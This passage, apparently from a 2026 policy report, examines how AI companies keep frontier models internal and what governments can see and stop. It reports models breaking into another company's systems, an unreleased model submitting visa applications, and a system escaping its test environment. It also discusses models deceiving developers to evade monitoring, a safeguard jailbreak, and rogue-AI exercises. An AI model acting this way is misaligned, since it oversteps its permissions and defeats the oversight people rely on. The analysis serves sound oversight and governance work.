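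Outsiders can check some achievements of unreleased models without access to the models themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but it is little evidence of how well the model would run a research programme or whether it would obey instructions.

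The public learned about another unreleased model through an accident. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and that one of the models was an internal prototype "never intended for public release".

### Telling the government first

The most detailed case so far concerns encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

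Two Axios articles supply much of the chronology. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) covers the week of public warnings, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the private talks before that week. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main American codebreaking agency.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
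| From summer | AI companies told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress | Nothing |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers | Unreleased models had found it, and outside experts thought it impractical |
| 2 December | The NSA called for faster encryption upgrades | AI companies had privately reported something that worried the agency |
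| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement | Unreleased models had also found weaknesses in encryption already in use |
| 6 December | Axios reported on the private talks | The government had asked the companies to pause this research |

The public therefore heard about the problem two to six months after the government did. The companies are not publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the companies knew before telling officials, and "promptly" could mean a day or several weeks.

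According to VandeHei, Google had also reported progress, though less. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. That is compatible with the joint statement's assurance that the public faced no immediate threat, but it sounds much more worrying. To judge the threat, outsiders would need to know how much compute an attack would take, and neither account gives a figure. It is also unclear whether all the companies paused when the government asked them to.

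The delay had a reasonable purpose. Security researchers often report a flaw privately so that defenders can fix it before attackers learn of it, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. But replacing encryption takes years, and banks and hospitals could have started months earlier if they had known. The secrecy also didn't prevent alarm. Caputo and colleagues describe rumours that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous problem with large implications for encryption, and official messages that confused even security experts. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and a US official eventually assured people that they didn't need to hoard food.

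VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, sometimes delays them, and acts in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models. If this is right, officials may now know much more than they did when Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month without their knowledge. But VandeHei doesn't name his sources or the models, and the NSA may not see every model.

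### The case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo predicted much of this pattern in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He argued that companies would by default hide AGI (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) for some months, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a possible shutdown.

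He still expected them to tell the White House. If they hid the project from the president and an employee spoke up, the government might shut it down. A president who already knew about the project would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

On safety, Kokotajlo argued that strict security would leave only a few dozen people to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which of their worries to take seriously. Some faults would be easy to find and fix, but others would lead the AI to stop people from noticing them. Once an AI was more capable than its developers and had wide access to their systems, a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic, and he expected hurried, largely automated research to produce several. He estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

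Stix and colleagues add that internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones. Developers experiment with versions that comply with every request, including harmful ones, and an internal model might have permission to change the code that trains its successor. Companies also have less commercial reason to make a model safe if no customer will use it. They present this as a plausible risk, since there was no public evidence of how companies set up their internal systems.

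Secrecy would be dangerous even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because they would have unprecedented power over everyone else. Kokotajlo suggests they might hesitate to give up that power if they feared being tried for earlier reckless decisions.

He once thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would find out anyway, just as Soviet leaders had learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress had.

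That comparison is weaker for competition between American companies, which presumably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. They might learn a lot from a competitor's disclosures. Whether this would be bad for safety depends on what the leader would do with a longer lead. A company that would spend the extra months on safety work has a fair argument for not disclosing, but outsiders can't hold it to that plan.

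### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy is hard to object to. It helps protect models from theft and misuse, and it gives companies a reason to pay for research. Companies also delay releases to test their models, which people who worry about AI risk are unlikely to oppose. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4.

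These are mostly reasons to withhold a model or the details of how it works. They are weaker reasons to hide that it exists and roughly what it can do, because a company can publish test scores without giving anyone access.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because even an announcement without details can be useful to a rival. It shows that a goal is achievable and may help the rival raise money to pursue it. In the encryption case, the companies withheld even the name of the affected algorithm, which would have shown attackers where to look. In such cases, a company could tell a regulator or an independent expert more than it tells the public.

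### What companies could tell outsiders

Kokotajlo's proposals rely mainly on openness to the public. Company leaders would promise not to train AGI in secret. Once their models reached certain test scores, companies would publish their best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they think the system is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval.

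Charnock and colleagues proposed a more modest scheme in April 2026. California and the EU already require some reporting on internal use but do not specify in much detail what to report, so the proposal lists questions that a company should answer.

| Subject | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests relevant to AI research; the share of compute for running models that goes to internal ones |
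| Usage | What tasks the models do; whether they work for minutes, hours or days without human steering; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models; whether it has tested if they can consistently fool the monitors |
| Governance | Which uses it prohibits; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

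Under the scheme, a company would have to report on any model that does important work internally, such as writing training software, even if customers can use it too.

How a company splits its compute between customers and internal models is especially informative, because a large shift toward internal models may mean it is automating its research. But rivals could draw the same conclusion and speed up, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public only summaries and sharing the sensitive details privately with regulators or trusted auditors. Companies would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

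Scores may become less useful because the most capable models are already near the maximum on some of the suggested tests. A company might also be embarrassed to admit that its models work with little supervision. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't entirely remove that problem.

An experiment earlier in 2026 showed that companies will share a good deal with outsiders they trust. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit AI evaluator access to their most capable internal models, let it read the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how their staff used AI. None of the companies had the right to approve the final report.

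The companies did, however, have the right to withdraw without anyone knowing and to remove non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An invited evaluator also can't easily establish that a company has no better model than the one it provides for testing.

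### How long a gap could stay unseen

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically learned of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. The cases that Stix and colleagues collected broadly fit this guess. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out six months later. OpenAI held back Voice Engine, a speech model, for more than a year. The list can't include models that companies used internally and then retired without disclosing them.

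Competitors probably can't stay far behind for long without noticing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people vote on models' answers. In March, the best public models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so voters would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth's only about 53 percent of the time. Internal models may be further apart, but Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. The public may still not find out what a rival knows, since the rival may have the same reasons to keep quiet.

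Open models, whose weights anyone can download, roughly limit how long a capability can remain exclusive. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) puts them 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on sale, based on tests with unpublished questions. If companies' internal models are another three to nine months ahead, open models would match them after about 11 to 19 months, though by then the leading company would presumably have something better.

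Employees are the most likely source of an earlier warning, as Mills's article shows. As with a covert state project, they could become a weaker source if AI takes over most of the research. Investors would notice if a company kept spending more on compute while its sales stayed flat, but they would be less likely to notice if it kept its best model to itself and sold weaker ones successfully.

There is less evidence about companies outside the United States. The Axios articles and the METR report cover only American companies, so they don't show what a Chinese developer might be holding back.

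At the current pace, a large lead would probably become public within about a year, even if outsiders couldn't measure it well. But if AI made algorithmic progress ten times faster, a company that kept a model secret for six months could make as much progress in that time as now takes five years.

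## What governments can now see and stop

In the United States, a large AI company that uses a powerful model internally must send California a confidential summary of the risks every few months, and from January 2027 it must also send one to New York. Federal officials often learn more, and sooner, but only because companies choose to tell them. No American law gives an official clear authority to stop a company from training a model or using it internally, although the federal government forced two released models offline for 18 days in June 2026.

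### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about two-thirds of that compute, which would have put it outside the law. As algorithms improve, a growing number of strong models could fall below the threshold unless the legislature lowers it.

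Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around its developer's oversight. The company sends a summary of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses.

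New York's RAISE Act is similar. The table compares the two.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Risks of internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |
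| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Developers must register | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest of these companies and trivial for the leading developers. The prospect of an embarrassing public lawsuit by the state's attorney general is more likely to make the leading developers comply.

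The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, but few events trigger them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state definitions of an incident mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, so it is unclear whether California's law would have required a report.

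Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028. In California and New York, officials mostly have to trust what a company reports about its own models.

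### Duties that begin only at release

California law requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, before deploying it. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish this report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* covers this problem in the rules that governments had adopted or proposed by January 2026. The clearest case was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. Regulators could have demanded a company's code, data and model weights if they knew which company to ask, but they could have enforced the bill only against systems that a company released.

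California's and New York's laws mention internal use, but parts of them apply only once a company uses a model "extensively", which neither law defines. Fifty researchers consulting a model every day might count as extensive use. It is less clear whether one researcher directing ten thousand copies would, though that is probably more dangerous.

Internal models also change more often than public ones, because a company has to keep each version it sells fairly stable for customers but can retrain an internal model at any time. The state laws don't specify which changes require a new report before the next quarterly one, so a summary sent in March could describe a model that the company replaced in February.

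The paper's last criticism is that states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and can't check them independently. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. The paper compares legal texts and doesn't show that any company has used these gaps. It would be hard for outsiders to find out, because the quarterly summaries are confidential.

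### Employees who speak up

Since regulators can't easily check a summary, they depend on staff to tell them when one is wrong. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

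The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see a new model's test scores would have to rely on California's general law, which protects workers who report suspected violations. Keeping a strong model secret may not be a violation, so that law might not help. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. In the EU, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

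Some employees have spoken up anyway. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations cited several whistleblower accounts from that summer (ARI, 2026). The groups wanted mandatory independent audits and examination of models before internal as well as external use.

### How release came to need approval

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

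Trump's administration changed course after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws. On 2 June he signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes how the process works, including classified benchmarks run by the NSA. Developers don't have to take part, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order explicitly states that it isn't intended to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

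Ten days later the government acted as though it had a licensing power. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with extra safeguards. The Miami Herald reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested and approved the model. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5.

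Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated in a signed letter.

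Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release, share information about attacks on its safeguards, and set aside compute for joint research. The department reserved the right to reinstate the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

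OpenAI cooperated without a letter. On 26 June it limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said such a process should not become permanent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight."

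By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could refer to approval before release as the administration's current approach. That approach rests on a voluntary order, private promises, and companies' knowledge of what happened to Anthropic. VandeHei reports that officials have since rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that this arrangement is enough to make companies comply.

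### Whether the June letter was lawful

Commerce used the "is informed" letter, a tool it had previously used against chip exports. Such a letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction, and it takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them.

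The legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the technology, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access is not a release, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

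The government's best reply is that customers could copy a model by distillation, so access may eventually amount to a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the US as an export.

The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreigners from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether it was lawful.

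The legal authority is stronger for models used internally. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law fits the weights themselves best, and that a control on weights would apply to foreign employees who work with them but not to ordinary customers. The government could therefore send such a letter about a model that a company had never released, provided the government knew the model existed.

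But the letter would stop less than it did in June. An employer knows which of its staff are citizens or permanent residents, and those staff could keep using the model. Losing its foreign researchers would badly hurt an AI company today, but would hurt it less if AI did most of the research.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump has called it "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

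In the task force's first case, an unreleased model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force's leaders then warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

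Officials could learn more from reports of this kind than from those California's law requires, because a company would have to report a breach before anyone was hurt. But no statute backs the demand. It also covers only things that go wrong, so a company would have nothing to report if its model became much better at AI research and behaved well.

At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, it also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

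In early December the companies agreed to deadlines for the accord's promises. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

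Hiring an auditor in four weeks is fast by regulatory standards. Illinois can compel an audit but will not do so until 2028. Until then, how much auditors learn will depend on what the companies let them see, as it did when METR examined four companies' internal models earlier in 2026.

### Bills that would put this into law

Congress has spent much of 2026 drafting alternatives. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would have created federal oversight of frontier developers and overridden a wide range of state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal framework proposed so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance.

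On 23 July, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced its oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill went from draft to introduction in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In the press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

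In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophe. It would let the government block a release and let the company challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This draft, too, would have overridden state AI laws. The quarterly summaries to California are the only routine reports on internal models that American law now requires, so an override would leave officials knowing less about these models unless a federal law replaced those reports.

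The three main bills in December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
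| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Tests before internal use as well as release | A licence before release | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses a company automating its own research in secret. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed other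 people.

A limit on inputs such as compute would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, because counting chips is easier than measuring progress. Evaluators inside the company would also have to notice if its staff ran a stronger model elsewhere, but because they work there every day, they have a much better chance of noticing than an office that receives a quarterly summary.

The MONITOR Act would make the current practice law. It would probably give companies clearer rules and procedures, which Anthropic lacked in June. But a licence for release has little effect on a company that doesn't plan to release anything, and if getting one were slow or uncertain, a company could have another reason to keep its best model internal.

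None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that are unfinished when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act's most important provisions would not take effect until 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### Asking a court to stop development

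Nonprofits are also asking a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

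An order like that would go further than anything the state laws or the executive order allow, since it could halt training. It is also unlikely, because California generally lets private parties sue under its main unfair-competition law only if they have lost money or property, and the harm in this case is mostly in the future. The suit may be more useful as a source of information. If it survives the early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, possibly including some about unreleased models, though a judge would probably keep the most sensitive ones confidential.

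### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach that amount, which can be before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The Act is less clear about models used only inside the company. A recital excludes them unless their use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* cites provisions on systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Of these systems, the Act exempts only those made and used solely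 for scientific research. The Act might therefore cover a model that writes a company's commercial software, though the company might dispute this. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies must send the Commission a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market, but they must report serious incidents at any stage.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so an unreleased model needs no approval under them. Chinese officials may still know a great deal about such models. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations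 and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside most large companies. With these means, the government can ask a company about its best model without a reporting rule, but other governments learn nothing from such conversations.

### A stronger model in January 2027

Suppose a Californian company finishes training a much stronger model on 15 January 2027, using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company has revenue far above $500 million, has signed the September accord, and sells older models in New York, Illinois and Europe. Its researchers start using the new model that day, and the company has no plans to release it.

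| Who | What the company must tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of its own assessment of the risks of internal use | About 31 March, if it reports by calendar quarter |
| New York | A similar summary | About the same time |
| Illinois | The results of an independent audit | 2028 |
| US federal government | Nothing by law | No deadline |
| European Commission | That the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, if the AI Act applies to it | Within two weeks of knowing that it will |
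| Chinese government | Nothing | No deadline |
| The public | Nothing about this particular model | No deadline |

So California would wait about 11 weeks for a document that the company wrote itself. That would be over 40 percent of a six-month takeoff. The summary would describe risks, so it might not reveal how far ahead of public models the new one was. The officials who read it work for an agency that mainly handles fires and earthquakes. They may pass incident reports on to the federal government, but they have no power to stop the model.

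Federal officials might well know much earlier. Several companies told officials early about their progress on encryption, and a company that had just promised to cooperate would take a risk by hiding a major advance. The auditor it hired in December might also find out, as might its board committee at the end of January. But they would all learn only what the company decided to share. If its leaders feared that officials would delay the work or take control of it, they could say nothing in January without breaking any federal disclosure rule.

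Suppose instead that on 1 February the model breaks out of its test environment, copies some files from another company, and hurts nobody. The task force would expect the company to tell it promptly. The reporting deadlines of 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California would apply only if the event met the legal definition of a critical safety incident, and the company's own lawyers would judge that first. If they decided that the model had deceived its developer and that this had materially raised the risk of catastrophe, the company would have to report to New York within 72 hours of that decision and to California by 16 February.

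Once officials knew about the model, the Commerce Department could send a letter within hours, as it did in June. The company would have to end its foreign staff's access to the model or apply for licences. It could keep the model running for everyone else while its lawyers argued about the rest, unless the president found a broader power to use against it.

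## How institutions might react under pressure: exercises, polls and political analysis

Presidents have broader powers over industry than those used in the export-control letter of June 2026, but the law doesn't show whether a president would use them against an AI company. The closest thing to an experiment is a tabletop exercise, in which people play officials in an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025.

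### Two hours as the president's advisers

In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national security officials. In the first round of this exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

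The players' advice depended mostly on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. They wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if the cause was a rogue AI, and the government could hardly do both. Many players also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

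A second RAND scenario is more relevant to a national AI project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report, summarises six runs of it. In it, American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI itself and asks for direct government support. Players who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold China back. Those who most feared the technology were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster action, which meant bypassing normal government procedures.

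RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions about a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals use for cyberattacks. Players disagreed about when a rise in attacks becomes a national crisis. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. In the second round, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the government lost the leverage it had with FlowGPT.

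Longer games let players make and break agreements. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the US, China and AI developers racing towards transformative AI. Facilitators who ran it 43 times over four years saw players repeatedly reach international agreements but struggle to make them last.

In the AI Futures Project's own exercises, players take the roles of governments, AI companies, the safety community and the AI itself. These exercises informed *AI 2027*, a story in which the government reacts late and then merges projects. In its slower ending, the president makes five trailing companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent.

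### Why players' choices are weak evidence

Current or former government principals and staff filled only 17 of the 50 player places in the Los Angeles scenario, and analysts filled the rest. In one session, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. Players had two hours and no preparation, and they did not have to worry about voters, donors or lawsuits. The scenario also begins with a disaster, so it can't show whether a government would act before one.

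The instructions players receive can largely determine the result of an exercise. One participant played two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise. The humans won easily when an unusually alarmed and competent American government led a pause. When China got that role and the others behaved as people expect them to, the AIs won easily. Players may also overlook strategies that real people would try. After a reader suggested some that had never come up in the group's games, a team member found them plausible and wondered whether the players had lacked imagination.

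Exercises are better at exposing gaps than at predicting what officials would do. If experienced officials look for a plan and cannot find one, that is useful to know even if they would behave differently in a real crisis. RAND uses its exercises mainly to find such gaps, and asks what information, capabilities and plans the players wished they had.

### Little action until an incident

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. They doubt officials can deal with most of AGI's effects in advance, because those effects could be very large and are very uncertain. Officials also have a political reason to wait, since a restriction has immediate costs for companies and investors, while nobody can point to the accident it prevented.

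After a crisis, governments can do things that had seemed impossible. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives the example of Covid, when governments imposed months of lockdowns and made trillions of dollars in payments, though few people had expected either just weeks earlier. So a plan written beforehand would be useful even if no politician would support it yet.

In 2026 the US government moved sooner than this prediction implies. The warning about Mythos led it to set up a testing programme within two months, although the model had not caused a disaster. But hacking was a threat that intelligence agencies already understood. If a model's main danger were that it sped up AI research, there might be no obvious victim and no agency responsible for the risk.

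### Licensing and evaluators

Others expect governments to inspect and approve AI models, as they do with medicines and aircraft, because officials need to know what a model can do and companies want to know how to get it approved. This prediction was mostly right in 2026, except that approval began before any law required it. Companies soon wanted a more predictable process.

In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to design. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and was modeled on FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms with their funding and under the commission's supervision. A Lawfare article by the person who had proposed such a body in April describes how quickly the idea spread. Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis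 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted it working before the end of the year. In October, however, the administration announced a different body, the Super Intelligence Force.

Proposals for evaluation differ in how much power the evaluator would have. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading of the blueprint, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI would not be able to block a release and that its reviews would bind companies only as far as it had staff to carry them out. Officials would have had less power under that system than they used against Anthropic in June.

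### Taking over the companies

A government that sees AI as decisive for military power may not want to leave it in private hands. *Radical Optionality* summarises the best-known version of this argument, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He thinks the US will eventually have to ban private work on transformative AI and run its own "AGI Manhattan Project". Futurism quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project.

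People usually mention the Defense Production Act in this context. This Korean War-era law lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could probably use these powers to demand computing time from an AI company, and it might try to direct chips to a favoured developer, as in *AI 2027*.

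The Act doesn't clearly allow the president to take ownership of a company. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. A president who wanted to own an AI company would probably need a new law and a great deal of money from Congress.

Threatening to use the Act is easier. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead punished the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

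Governments can also increase their control gradually. *What AI nationalization could really look like* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, who says there are degrees of nationalisation and considers an outright purchase implausible. The article describes a federal takeover of a leading developer as highly unlikely outside an extraordinary crisis, and a softer version, through reviews before release, procurement conditions and national-security contracts, as easier to imagine.

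Anthropic's June promises and the government's reported rejection of several models are already partial steps towards that softer version. But the companies still own their models, keep the profits and decide what to train. Letting officials decide what a company trains would be a much bigger step towards a national project than adding another review before release.

### What a national project would need

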